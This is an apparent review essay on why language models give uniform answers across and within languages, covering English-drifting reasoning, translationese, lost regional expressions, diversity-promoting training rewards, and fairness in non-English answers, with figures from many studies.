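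Keeping the reasoning in Ukrainian has a drawback. The table shows results for Llama 3.2 3B, in percent. The figures before training are the figures after training minus the published changes.

| Training | School problems, accuracy | School problems, Ukrainian words | Harder problems, accuracy | Harder problems, Ukrainian words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 82.9 | 35.6 | 78.3 |
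| Ukrainian problems, standard settings | 70.9 | 0.3 | 47.6 | 5.6 |
| Ukrainian problems, top-p 0.8 | 64.2 | 81.9 | 35.8 | 83.2 |
| Ukrainian problems, temperature 0.8 | 65.6 | 81.2 | 37.4 | 81.0 |
| Problems in four languages | 63.5 | 79.6 | 33.2 | 77.5 |

The three remedies kept more than half of the gain in accuracy on school problems but lost nearly all of it on harder ones, where training in four languages left the model slightly worse than before. An extra reward for staying in the right language also preserved the Ukrainian but reduced the gain. Outside mathematics, the loss in accuracy can be small. On a Korean test of general knowledge, a Qwen model scored 31.0% with the extra reward and 31.5% without it.

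Newer models have a related weakness. In *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026), Qwen3-8B solved 92.6% of problems in five non-English languages in at least one of 16 attempts. It scored only 30.6% on a stricter measure that also required a finished solution in the right language. The model left solutions unfinished no more often than it did in English, so the lower score seems to come mainly from solutions in the wrong language.

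None of these experiments measured variety, but *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* found that answers vary less when a model reasons in English or a language close to it. If a model asked in Ukrainian reasons in English, its Ukrainian answers should become less varied and more like its English ones. That is plausible for reasoning models, but the drift toward English was observed on problems with one right answer. Further tests would have to show whether the same models also reason in English when asked for a wedding toast.

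### Examples shared between languages and models

Developers often have few post-training examples in smaller languages, so they translate English ones. A model trained on the same answers in 20 languages is likely to repeat them in all 20. Training competing models on the same examples could likewise make their answers similar. Thousands of developers can fine-tune on the output of the same few teacher models, much as the reasoning version of Olmo 3 was trained on the output of two.

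Little direct evidence exists on whether translated examples cause uniformity. In *English is Not All You Need*, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models 220 times on parallel translations of maths problems and software tasks, varying which languages they included. Adding even one other language to English improved performance both in English and in languages absent from the training, so skills carry over between languages. The answers a model gives most often may carry over too, but Dhaliwal and colleagues measured only performance.

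### Which cause fits which finding

The causes make different predictions, which the table sets out. "Higher" and "lower" variety are relative to English.

| Possible cause | Variety within a non-dominant language | Similarity across languages |
|---|---|---|
| Little or narrow pretraining text | Lower | No clear prediction |
| Post-training mostly in English | Higher if the narrowing carries over partly, equal if fully | Higher if English favourites carry over |
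| Raters' taste for familiar answers | Lower where there are many ratings | Depends on where the raters come from |
| English-like internal processing | About equal | Higher |
| Reasoning that drifts into English | About equal | Higher |
| Translated post-training examples | Lower than with native examples | Higher |

Post-training is the best candidate explanation for why answers vary so little within languages that a model handles well. It has the clearest evidence in English, and it could explain why models that handle a language better give more uniform answers in it, if those models also had more post-training in that language. English-like processing and translated examples are better explanations for GPT-4o's nearly identical story morals across 14 languages, but neither explains why a model repeats itself so much within a single language.

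The small homogenisation gap in Basque could mean that post-training had little effect on Basque output, but broken text or an unusual set of human answers would also produce a small gap. None of the causes explains why American models also seem more repetitive in Chinese than in English.

### An experiment to separate the causes

The most useful experiment would hold pretraining fixed and vary only the language of post-training. Researchers could take one multilingual base model that writes decent Polish and make five copies:

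- one with no post-training, prompted with a few examples so that it answers requests
- one with English examples only
- one with the same examples translated into Polish
- one with examples that Polish speakers wrote themselves
- one with English and native Polish examples together

Each Polish set should match the English one in number, length and type of task. The researchers would then ask every copy the same open-ended questions many times in both languages, and count only good answers.

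If the copy post-trained only on English examples gives narrow answers in English but varied ones in Polish, post-training mostly affects the language it is done in. If its Polish answers narrow just as much, the effect carries over to Polish, and adding Polish examples should make little further difference. If the base model's most frequent answers are already the same in both languages, post-training didn't create that overlap. If the copy trained on translated examples gives Polish answers that are closer to the English ones than those from the copy trained on native examples, that would suggest translation is a cause of sameness.

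This design can't rule out English-like internal processing, because all five copies share it. To do that, researchers would need to put another base model, with more Polish in its pretraining, through the same five versions. They could also push the middle layers away from English and check whether the content of the Polish answers changes. The 220 runs by Dhaliwal and colleagues show that experiments on this scale are feasible, and the main addition would be repeated answers.

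### Training for more variety

Preference training usually draws its candidate answers from models whose answers cover a narrow range, so raters can't choose an answer outside it. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose between answers that expressed different values. People within each country differed widely, but the range of 21 models' English answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. This problem differs from typicality bias, in which raters see a varied set and still pick the familiar answer. One remedy is to change which answers raters see.

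When the models wrote four answers independently, on average only 15% of the sets contained an answer that leaned traditional, and 30% contained one that leaned towards survival values. Asking a model for four answers at once "that represent diverse values" raised these shares to 60% and 53%. Zhang, Milli and colleagues call this *negatively correlated sampling*, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

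They then trained Llama models to favour each of the four values, using requests from PRISM, an existing dataset of people's preferences. With independently written candidates, the fine-tuned models expressed the intended value more than the original model only about half the time, which is no better than chance. With negatively correlated candidates, they did so about 70% to 90% of the time. Negatively correlated candidates from one model also worked better than independent candidates from 21 models. GPT-4o labelled the training data and judged the results, so its errors could affect both, but it had the same two roles in every condition.

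The same method produced Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. Because 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English, the dataset could supply the non-English preferences that post-training lacks. But the training experiment does not show that the dataset makes answers more varied. The experiment used PRISM, which is about 99% English, and tested whether a model could move towards one chosen value, a test that a model would pass even if it gave the same traditional answer every time.

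A more direct remedy is to reward variety during training. *Creative Priming* (2026) describes a reward that multiplies an answer's quality by its difference from the other answers in a group. In a version taken from an earlier method called DARLING, a classifier sorts G answers into classes with the same meaning, and each answer receives

reward = quality × (G − size of its class) / (G − 1)

Suppose a model writes eight metaphors about time, six with a river, one with a thief and one with a sandwich. Each river metaphor's quality score is multiplied by 2/7 (0.29), while the thief and sandwich metaphors keep their full scores. Multiplying is safer than adding because an incoherent answer with a quality of zero still scores zero, however unusual it is. *Creative Priming* also describes a version that uses a soft threshold to convert quality to a scale from 0 to 1. Well above the threshold,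 more polish adds almost nothing to the score, so being different from the other answers matters more.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) gives the model explicit markers for different ways of answering, so that changing the marker should change the kind of answer.

A diversity reward for Basque would depend on a quality score and a classifier that both work in Basque. If the quality score missed bad grammar or false statements, training would reward the model for producing new variations of them. The reward also compares answers to one prompt in one language, so it could increase variety within Polish and within Korean but still leave both languages with the same range of answers. Comparing Polish and Korean answers together would reward differences between the languages, but on a factual question it would also reward the model for stating different facts in each.

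## What happens to the wording and to people's own writing

A model could give Polish users a wide range of ideas and still write them in Polish that sounds translated from English. English-like phrasing makes languages more similar in form, even when the content differs. The loss of rare words and regional expressions is a separate effect that reduces variety within one language. Both effects could spread beyond the model's answers, because people who write with a model's help may pick up its wording. Nearly all the evidence on this spread concerns variety within English.

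### Where translated-sounding text comes from

Linguists call the typical features of translated text *translationese*, a term that Gellerstam introduced in 1986 in a study of Swedish novels translated from English. Translators must keep the original's meaning while using another grammar, and some habits of the source language survive. Translators also tend to simplify and spell out what the original leaves implicit. Each sentence may be correct, but certain words and constructions appear too often or too rarely. Simple software can detect these patterns and identify the source language, according to *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026).

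A model may learn translationese from translated training data, or produce it because it chooses words through an English-like internal form. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) cites a study in which annotators marked unnatural passages in models' translations. That study found a lot of translationese and traced it to the training data. Machine translations have a poorer vocabulary and fewer word forms than native text, so a model that learns from them could sound foreign and also lose variety within the language.

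### How rare words drop out

Most words in any language are rare, and together they form the long "tail" of its vocabulary. In *Losing our Tail, Again*, Vanmassenhove (2025) argues that this tail shrinks when models learn from text that other models wrote.

A rare word form can disappear by chance when one model's output is the next model's only training text. Suppose a form occurs once in a million words and the first model writes three million words. The form should appear three times on average, but there is a 5% chance that it never appears, and then the next model cannot learn it. If it appears just once, the next model will probably use it about once in three million words, and the chance of losing it in the following round rises to 37%. Sampling settings that discard improbable tokens speed up the loss.

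Vanmassenhove and colleagues saw this in earlier experiments with translation systems. The systems translated the English "president" into French as the masculine "président" far more often than as the feminine "présidente". After repeated training, the feminine plural "présidentes" disappeared. French grammar requires that form, so dropping it is an error as well as a loss of variety.

Real training is less extreme, because developers keep adding human-written text, which brings rare forms back. *Losing our Tail, Again* is a position paper and does not measure how fast any language is losing words. Vanmassenhove expects languages with little text and many word endings to be affected most, which is plausible but untested.

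According to the paper, a single text by a model may have a richer vocabulary than a single text by a person, because the model has learned from millions of writers. Researchers can see the loss of variety only by comparing many texts by the model with texts by many people.

### English patterns in other languages

An early attempt to measure a model's foreign accent came from Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?* They chose 3,722 topics that have Wikipedia articles in English, Chinese and French, and had six small open-weight models describe each topic in all three languages. They then compared how often the models and the Wikipedia articles used each word, with a measure called Jensen-Shannon divergence:

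JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(w) log [P(w) / M(w)] + ½ Σ Q(w) log [Q(w) / M(w)]

P(w) and Q(w) are the shares of word w in the human and the generated text, and M(w) is their average. The result is zero if every word has the same share in both texts. The table gives the result as a percentage for three of the models.

| Text compared with human text | English | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other human text | 23.1 | 24.3 | 25.9 |
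| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 23.3 | 28.7 | 39.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 25.3 | 31.2 | 37.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.8 | 31.5 | 33.3 |

The models' word choice was close to the human baseline in English, less so in French and least so in Chinese. Their grammar is evidence that their Chinese resembled English, which the word-choice comparison alone can't show. English speakers usually put "and" between two adjectives, while Chinese speakers often leave it out. Adjectives joined by "and" occurred 37 times per 40,000 three-word sequences in native English, four times in native Chinese and 22 times in Llama 3.1's Chinese. Passives such as "he was named" occurred 175, 10 and 56 times respectively.

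The models wrote more natural Chinese when instructed in Chinese than in English, but for French the effect of the prompting language depended on the model. Guo, Conia and colleagues partly corrected the accent by training models to prefer native Chinese answers to versions translated into English and back. On question answering, this training brought Llama 3.1's grammar closer to human Chinese (from 12.2 to 9.4 on their measure of divergence), but its vocabulary hardly changed.

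Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, tested two larger models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. For each language, they trained a classifier to tell native text from human translations. These classifiers were over 99% accurate in English, German, Spanish and Greek, and 87.5% accurate in Pashto. When the models wrote texts directly in each language, the classifiers labelled 60.2% of Gemini's German texts and 37.6% of Llama's as translations. In Spanish the figures were 56.6% and 34.7%. The classifiers labelled English texts as translations less often.

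Both models' output sounded less translated in Greek and Pashto than in German and Spanish, although far less text exists in Greek and Pashto. Having less text in a language therefore does not necessarily make the output sound more like English. Valentini and colleagues suggest that German and Spanish training data may contain more translations from English, or that English patterns are harder to suppress in languages that resemble English. The Pashto result is the least certain, because some of the Wikipedia articles used as native text may be translations.

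Native readers noticed fewer signs of translation than the classifier did. A German reader judged none of Gemini's sentences to be translated, and a Spanish reader flagged 28.6% of each model's sentences. One reason is that the models mostly avoid conspicuous words such as "äußerst" (extremely), which is typical of German translations. They use ordinary words such as "auch" (also) at a rate closer to that of translations, but readers seldom notice how often such words appear. The comparison is also uneven, because the readers judged single sentences while the classifier was given passages of about 2,000 tokens. The readers' test used only 60 sentences per language, and the readers were co-authors of the study.

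### Urdu stories with the wrong details

A text can be worded naturally without fitting the place it describes. *Multilingual in Name Only?* (Adeeba, Khan and colleagues, September 2026) tested Urdu stories for both qualities. The researchers gave GPT-5.1, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-3.1 the same 31 titles and asked for a 2,000-word story set in Pakistani culture for each. Eleven titles were classed as Urdu literature, ten came from short fiction in other languages, four were fables and six were invented by the research team. One native speaker marked the errors in all 93 stories, and four others checked 60 of them, with good agreement (0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

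The stories read fluently but contained about six errors each in grammar, spelling and spacing. That figure excludes errors of gender and case agreement. For every model, the published count of those errors is the same as the count of meaningless sentences, which looks like a copying mistake.

The cultural errors are fewer but more revealing. In one story, a rickshaw driver mentions a "gas station", where Pakistanis would say "petrol pump". Urdu has separate words for maternal and paternal grandmothers, and DeepSeek used the paternal one for a maternal grandmother. In another story, a Muslim character is cremated, contrary to Islamic practice.

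Adeeba and colleagues counted only eight cases of Western objects or customs in Pakistani settings, so their claim of widespread cultural shallowness relies more on examples than on numbers. One example, yellow wallpaper in a village bedroom, probably came from the prompts, which included the title *The Yellow Wallpaper*.

Adeeba and colleagues also found that models often took literary titles literally. Ismat Chughtai's "The Quilt" is a story about hidden desire between women. Qwen wrote about an actual quilt and used the word 35 times, or 2.79 times per 100 words, compared with 0.52 in the original. Across four Urdu classics, the models repeated the title more often than the original author did in 11 of 12 comparisons. The researchers conclude that the models had not learned these stories in training. That may be so, but a person given only the title "The Quilt" might also write about a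 quilt.

When the same models wrote stories for seven of the translated titles in both Urdu and English, they repeated the title 3.5 to 5.8 times as often in Urdu. The Urdu stories were also more uniformly pleasant. In them, 81% of non-neutral relationships were friendly, compared with 64% in English. On these two measures, switching to Urdu made stories more formulaic. However, for a typical title, two models' Urdu stories had no character names in common.

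Grammar seems easier to repair than cultural detail. GPT-5.5 proofread 15 of the stories and matched about 90% of the language errors people had marked, but it left the gas station and the cremation in place. It was told to look only for language errors and meaningless sentences, though, so it might have caught the cultural errors if asked. Adeeba and colleagues expect similar results in other low-resource languages. Kinship errors seem likely in any language whose kinship terms make distinctions that English lacks, but the study tested only Urdu.

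### Regional expressions that disappear in rewriting

Many people use models to polish their own writing. An Indian office worker might write "Kindly do the needful and revert back at the earliest", and a model might change this to "Please complete the task and respond promptly". The change keeps the meaning but removes the phrases that mark the sentence as Indian English.

In *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026) measured such losses using 1,490 emails, social media posts and news articles in Indian, Singaporean, Nigerian and American English. They searched the texts for 108 markers of the three non-American varieties, including vocabulary ("prepone"), politeness conventions ("Respected Sir") and grammar ("discuss about"). Five open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters then rewrote every text.

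| Type of marker | Occurrences in the texts | Share removed when asked for professional, grammatical text |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 198 | 71.5% |
| Grammar | 166 | 56.3% |
| Vocabulary | 260 | 37.1% |
| All | 624 | 53.1% |

The paper's headline figure is much lower, at 10.3%. It averages over texts and all three instructions, and seems to count texts without any markers as having lost nothing. The 53.1% figure better reflects how often a regional expression is lost when someone asks for a more professional version. Some of the grammatical losses are what the user requested, since the instruction was to correct the grammar. That argument is harder to make for politeness, because replacing "Respected Sir" with "Hello" changes the relationship between writer and reader.

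Telling the models to preserve "cultural voice and regional expressions" reduced the average loss per text from 11.6% to 8.2%, or by 29%, with no loss of meaning. If the same reduction applied to individual markers, the models would still remove about 38% of them. Even this may overstate the benefit, because Mistral 7B, when given this instruction, more often kept a word such as "kindly" but lost its respectful function, and an automatic count treats the word as preserved. Forcing models to copy the marked phrases worked better, cutting the loss by 47% in a trial with 200 texts.

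Qwen3-8B removed the fewest markers, but its versions also strayed furthest from the original meaning, so a low removal rate does not always mean good rewriting. Navneet and colleagues did not ask speakers of the three varieties to judge the results, and they tested no proprietary models. Spanish, Arabic and Portuguese also have regional varieties that rewriting could flatten, but a study of English cannot show how much.

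### Indian and American writers with the same suggestions

Writing suggestions can influence a text before the writer has finished a sentence. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people from India and 58 from the United States to write in English. Each person described a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and wrote an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Some wrote without suggestions. Whenever the others paused briefly, GPT-4o offered a continuation in grey text, and they could accept it with one key or keep typing.

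Suggestions saved time for both groups, but the Americans benefited more. They also made the Indian participants write more like the Americans, both in content, such as a shift towards Western foods, and in style, with Indians describing their own dishes and festivals as an outsider might. This convergence between two groups writing in the same language is a third kind of uniformity, separate from a model repeating itself and from similarity across languages.

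Random assignment makes it likely that the suggestions caused the change. But each of the four groups had only 24 to 36 people, all from one online platform, and everyone wrote in English. Indians writing in Hindi or Tamil might receive suggestions with more local content, or suggestions that resemble translations of the English ones. The experiment doesn't show which is more likely.

### Less variation in style

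Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 880,000 texts from English-language sources in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026. For three collections (Reddit stories, local news and abstracts of computer science papers), they calculated how much the complexity of the writing varied between texts in each month.

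This variation declined in all three collections after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. In the abstracts, it was already falling and then fell faster. A rise in AI-written text also predicted a later fall in variation on Reddit and in the abstracts, but not in the local news. The Reddit result is fragile because the statistical test uses 20 months of past values from a series of only 83 months. These trends are consistent with models making writing more uniform, but other changes in who writes and why could also contribute.

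An experiment gives clearer evidence of cause. Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 2,000 stories and abstracts written before ChatGPT. The reported fall of 21% to 50% in variation comes from this experiment, not from the trends over time. The largest fall came when Llama rephrased the Reddit stories, and the smallest when Gemini rephrased the abstracts. However, variation rose when Llama corrected the grammar of the abstracts. Meaning changed little, with 87% of rewritten texts scoring above 0.95 for similarity to the original.

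Rewriting also hid some of what a text reveals about its author. Classifiers that predicted traits such as age, personality and political affiliation lost about six percentage points of accuracy on average, and they more often mistook authors for older people, men and Democrats. Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that some clues survived, such as the link between negative-emotion words and neuroticism, while the link between pronouns and extraversion weakened.

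Researchers who struggle to publish in a second language may welcome less variation. Dalaman, Kalay and Kettlewell (2025), in *Bridging Language Barriers*, found that language models have narrowed the gap in vocabulary diversity between native and non-native English-speaking researchers. These studies don't show whether Polish or Korean writing is becoming more uniform. Sourati and colleagues also used old models for rewriting, so the size of the effect may differ with current ones.

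### ChatGPT's favourite words in speech

In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024, revised July 2026), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues searched 824,634 podcast episodes, which a classifier had identified as spontaneous speech, for words that ChatGPT uses especially often. They chose unscripted speech because its words have to come from the speaker, while written text may come straight from a chatbot.

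Researchers estimated how often each word would have been used without ChatGPT, based on a weighted mix of other words whose frequency had followed the same course before its release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above the estimate 13 to 18 months after the release. It later fell to 15% below, around the time ChatGPT's free version changed models and people began to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more frequent, 13 of them clearly so. "Delve" rose by only 9% in a general sample of podcasts and fell slightly in sports podcasts.

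Yakura and colleagues also tested the effect directly in an experiment with 496 people. A chatbot played a picture-guessing game with them and used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". Players used the chatbot's word in 61% of their own descriptions and the other word in 17%. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures without the chatbot and still used its word in 58% of descriptions and the other word in 23%. When they had to choose between the two words, they picked the chatbot's 63% of the time.

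The experiment shows that people copy a chatbot's words for at least a few minutes, and the podcasts suggest that some words stay in people's speech longer. The evidence comes from English. People probably adopt a conversation partner's words in other languages too, but the words that models use unusually often will differ, and in German or Chinese they could include English-like phrases.

### When a shared assistant leads writers to one norm

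These studies compare groups of texts or follow them for a few years. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, use mathematics to explore where repeated use might lead. They describe a writer's style as a set of probabilities for different words and constructions. Writer i has a preferred style rᵢ, which never changes, and the assistant has a style q. With each use, the writer moves towards a mixture of the two, and eventually settles at:

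final style of writer i = (1 − λ) × rᵢ + λ × q

The number λ is the pressure to conform, from 0 (the writer ignores the assistant) to 1 (the writer copies it completely). If everyone uses the same assistant and has the same λ, the difference between any two writers shrinks to 1 − λ times the difference between their preferred styles. They all end up writing the same way only if λ is 1 or they preferred the same style to begin with.

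Retraining the shared assistant on its users' writing moves its style to an average of what the users prefer, but does not change how much difference remains among their writing. If the assistant writes Urdu in a style influenced by English, retraining would be an improvement, because the common style would become more like that of Urdu writers.

A personalised assistant learns partly from each writer's own text. If ρ is the share of the new text that comes from the individual and the rest comes from all users together, then:

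share of the original difference that remains = (1 − λ) / (1 − ρλ)

The table shows the result for a fairly strong pressure to conform, with λ at 0.6.

| Assistant | Difference between two writers that remains |
|---|---|
| Shared, never retrained | 40% |
| Shared, retrained on everyone's writing | 40% |
| Personalised, half from the writer's own text | 57% |
| Personalised, entirely from the writer's own text | 100% |

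Personalisation therefore helps only to the extent that the assistant learns from the individual. If it learns only from the combined text of all users (ρ = 0), it has the same effect on differences as a shared assistant.

Thejaswi and colleagues then let writers choose how much to conform. Each writer gains b from sounding like the norm, pays a cost c for giving up a preferred style, and gains θ from standing out. When b is greater than θ, the best choice for an individual is:

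λ = (b − θ) / (b − θ + c)

The best λ for the group is given by the same formula with 2θ in place of θ (as long as b is greater than 2θ), because each writer's distinctiveness also helps others stand out. With b at 3 and both c and θ at 1, individuals choose a λ of 0.67, but the group would be better off at 0.5. Even though nobody makes a mistake, the group ends up with less than half the diversity it would prefer, measured by squared differences in style. If people place no value on standing out, the two choices are the same and convergence is useful standardisation.

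The model applies to any language because its features are abstract, but nobody has estimated λ, ρ or θ from real writers in any language. Its assumption that preferences are fixed is also doubtful, since participants in Yakura and colleagues' experiment came to prefer the chatbot's words when given a choice, at least briefly. If preferences shift this way over years of use, even a fully personalised assistant would preserve only the differences that writers still want to keep.

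## What follows for cultural representation and fairness

It is not obvious that anyone is wronged when people who use the same assistant start to write alike. Critics of uniform answers make at least four different complaints, and each depends on a different premise.

| Complaint | What it compares | Premise it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Worse service | Quality of answers in different languages | The same request deserves an equally good answer in every language |
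| Missing local knowledge | Answers about a place and what people there know | The missing knowledge would have improved the answer |
| Stock portrayals | Variety of answers about a group, within one language | The group is more varied than the portrayals, and the portrayals affect how people see it |
| Shared narrowing | Answers that many different people receive | People lose something together even if each of them gets a good answer |

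A model that gives every Hindi speaker the same excellent wedding advice narrows their choices but serves none of them badly, whereas one whose Hindi advice is varied but often wrong leaves them more choice but often serves them badly. People who complain of worse service in their language are asking for more uniformity in quality across languages.

### Worse answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew

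Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, tested whether the quality of everyday advice depends on the prompting language. They wrote 20 requests modelled on real chatbot conversations, on topics such as sleep, retirement savings and learning to program. They tried to avoid cultural cues, though one request gives a house price in lakhs, an Indian unit. Gemini 2.5 Flash translated the requests from English into Hindi, Chinese, Brazilian Portuguese, Swahili and Hebrew.

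Five open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters answered each request ten times in each language, giving 1,200 answers per model. Another model, Cohere's Command A, scored the answers from 1 to 5 for completeness, language, accuracy, practicality and risk.

All five models did best in English. Answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were generally worse than those in English, Chinese and Portuguese. The main exception was Sarvam-M, a Mistral model tuned for Indian users, which did well in Hindi. Magistral, built on the same model, did not do well in Hindi, so post-training can change which users get good answers.

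The published test statistics imply that language accounts for roughly 51% to 77% of the variation in how each model's answers rank. The gap is therefore very consistent, but these statistics don't give its size in points.

Jain and Chopra translated a subset of the English answers into Hindi and the Hindi answers into English. The AI judge still scored the answers first written in English higher, even though they were now in Hindi. This is good evidence that the models wrote worse advice in Hindi, and that the judge was not just marking down Hindi text. The test did not cover Swahili or Hebrew, and it cannot rule out a judge that prefers English-style advice, because translation preserves the style of the advice. No human readers rated the answers.

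Jain and Chopra also argue that an answer's cultural context affects its quality. They translated all the answers into English and had the judge guess which culture each one reflected. It usually picked the culture they associated with the prompting language. Cultural context and quality therefore both changed with the prompting language, but limited Hindi training data could cause both changes.

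*Beyond Factual QA* (2026) reports a similar drop in Hindi when a model wrote questions and answers about mentorship. Dividing the work among several AI agents brought the Hindi results close to those in stronger languages, so at least some of the gap can be closed without training a new model.

### Missing knowledge and stock portrayals

Wright and colleagues found that models asked in English reproduce more of the English Wikipedia than of local-language editions, which gives some support to the complaint about missing knowledge. Jain and Chopra tested models with over 750 factual questions about the cultures of 29 regions. Qwen3-14B's accuracy differed between six languages by much more than chance would explain, while adding different random strings to the questions made no significant difference. A user can therefore miss a fact that the model would have given correctly in another language.

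Whether leaving out local references matters depends on the request. Someone planning a funeral in Kerala needs local knowledge, while someone asking how to sort a list in Python probably does not. Counting local references across all answers would give a model a higher score for adding them to both.

Adding local references can also make stereotyping worse, as in the Dutch answer that described an ideal job as cycling past cheese factories and windmills. These details are true of the Netherlands, but they appear too often. A fair test would compare how often they appear in the answers with how common they are in Dutch life.

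Rios-Sialer gives an English example about gender. Asked for a love story about a nurse, Claude 3.5 Haiku usually wrote about a woman in a relationship with a man. When the opening made the nurse male, the model wrote about same-sex relationships more often. Even when the story began with a nurse and "his partner", the model sometimes twisted the sentence to make the nurse a woman.

Rios-Sialer distinguishes three kinds of harm that such patterns can cause. Representational harm concerns how a group is portrayed, allocational harm concerns who receives opportunities or resources, and narrative harm concerns which lives people can imagine for themselves. The nurse stories are evidence of a skewed portrayal, but showing that they discourage men from nursing would require a study of readers.

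### Many people and few models

The complaint about shared narrowing is about similarity within and between models, whatever the language. One version concerns a future in which models learn mostly from text written by other models. Hodel and West (2025) simulated this process in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* to test whether several models preserve knowledge better than one.

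They divided a fixed collection of English Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. Each copy trained on its share and then wrote new text. Hodel and West pooled and shuffled the new text, dealt it out again as the next round's training data, and repeated the process for ten rounds. After each round they measured how well the models predicted real text that they had not trained on:

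perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln P(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

The single model did best at first because it had seen all the text. Its average performance since the start stayed the highest for three rounds in one model family and two in the other. Over all ten rounds, a group of four models did best in both families. The group of 16 started badly but improved over the rounds. With a model nearly three times as large, a group of 16 did best over ten rounds. Replacing 10% of the generated text with real text in each round reduced the differences but did not remove the benefit of having several models.

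Hodel and West's explanation is that a model learns little from its own output, while another model's output may contain something the first has lost. That is plausible, but the copies differed only because each received a random share of the same text. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the original text, not how many ideas its output contains. The models are also tiny by current standards, with 124 to 355 million parameters.

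The early disadvantage of dividing text among models could matter a great deal for small languages. Splitting the available Basque text among 16 developers might leave all of them with poor models. The single model's early advantage could disappear in some variants of the simulation, such as one where additional models brought additional text. That would favour finding new Basque sources over dividing the existing ones.

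### Requests that should get the same answer

One argument for uniformity is that a good model should give the same facts in every language. Jain and colleagues (a different group from Jain and Chopra) sort requests into eight types by what may differ between two good answers.

| Type of request | Example | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
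| Several correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | Which correct answer |
| Random choice | Rolling a die | The outcome |
| Problem with a checkable solution | The number of divisors of 196 | The method |
| Open design problem | A comfortable room that uses little energy | The approach |
| Encyclopaedia question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Theme, tone, structure |
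| Advice or opinion | A Mother's Day gift | The point of view |

Methods for increasing variety can introduce errors if they ignore the type of request. Jain and colleagues sampled five answers per question for questions with one correct answer. High temperatures and general instructions to be diverse produced about two different answers on average, so at least one was wrong. Instructions adapted to the type of request kept GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash to a single answer on these questions, and still increased variety in creative writing and advice.

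The adapted method works only if the model recognises the type of request. Proprietary models did so about 85% of the time and open-weight models about half the time. If a model recognised types less reliably in Hindi, the method could vary facts in Hindi that it keeps constant in English.

The scheme describes variety among answers to one prompt, which is separate from differences between languages. A die roll should vary, but the chance of a six should be the same in Hindi and English. A suggested Mother's Day gift should depend on the mother, not on the prompting language. The language itself is a good reason for a different answer in only a few of the eight types. Creative writing is the clearest case, because puns, rhymes and forms of address don't translate well.

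### Whether readers want variety

Wu and Piper found that readers preferred GPT-4o's story morals to human ones, although GPT-4o's were more uniform. A defender of uniformity could use this finding to make a strong case against giving some users less suitable answers just to make answers look varied across the whole population, since most users ask once and want the best answer.

Varying advice at random can match fewer users' preferences than always giving the same advice. Suppose 60% of users would prefer traditional advice and 40% modern advice, and the model cannot tell them apart. If it always gives traditional advice, 60% get what they prefer. If it chooses at random in the same proportions, the share falls to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%.

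However, a model that always follows the majority leaves the other 40% unsatisfied, and if tastes are stable, the same people lose out on every request. Offering both kinds of advice and letting the user choose satisfies everyone, though it makes the answer longer. Readers' preference for common answers is therefore a good reason to avoid random variety, but not a strong reason to withhold a choice.

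### Languages that many countries share

Varying answers by language can also stereotype a language's speakers. Arabic is an official language in more than 20 countries, and prompting in Arabic did not help models distinguish Algerian norms from Saudi ones. If a model treats Arabic as a sign of one culture, its answers will reflect the wrong culture for most of its Arabic-speaking users.

Jain and Chopra's judge had to assign each answer to English, Chinese, Indian, Brazilian, African or Jewish culture. The only label that fits Swahili is "African", which covers a whole continent. The only one that fits Hebrew is "Jewish", although about a fifth of Israel's citizens are Arabs and many of them speak Hebrew. An answer could therefore suit Dar es Salaam or Haifa well and still get a label that doesn't accurately describe that city.

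This objection applies equally to American defaults in English. Writing in English no more shows that an Indian wants American customs than writing in Hindi shows that someone wants a Hindu ceremony. A model can avoid stereotyping by using what the person says about the situation and asking for more detail when it matters.

### A medicine dose

A fair system gives the same daily paracetamol limit for a healthy adult every time, whether the user asks in English or Hindi. The number of tablets may vary with their strength. If the limit is 4,000 mg, that is eight tablets of 500 mg but only six of 650 mg, a common strength in India. An Indian user with 650 mg tablets therefore needs the same count whether they ask in English or Hindi.

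The difference between 400 mg and 4,000 mg may barely change an average similarity score, so the rate of harmful errors in each language is the better measure. *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual medical test, scores possible harm from 1 (possible death or severe harm) to 5 (little or no foreseeable harm). It flags language problems separately, so that a clumsy but safe answer in Hindi isn't counted as dangerous and an error is still caught when the wording is fluent.

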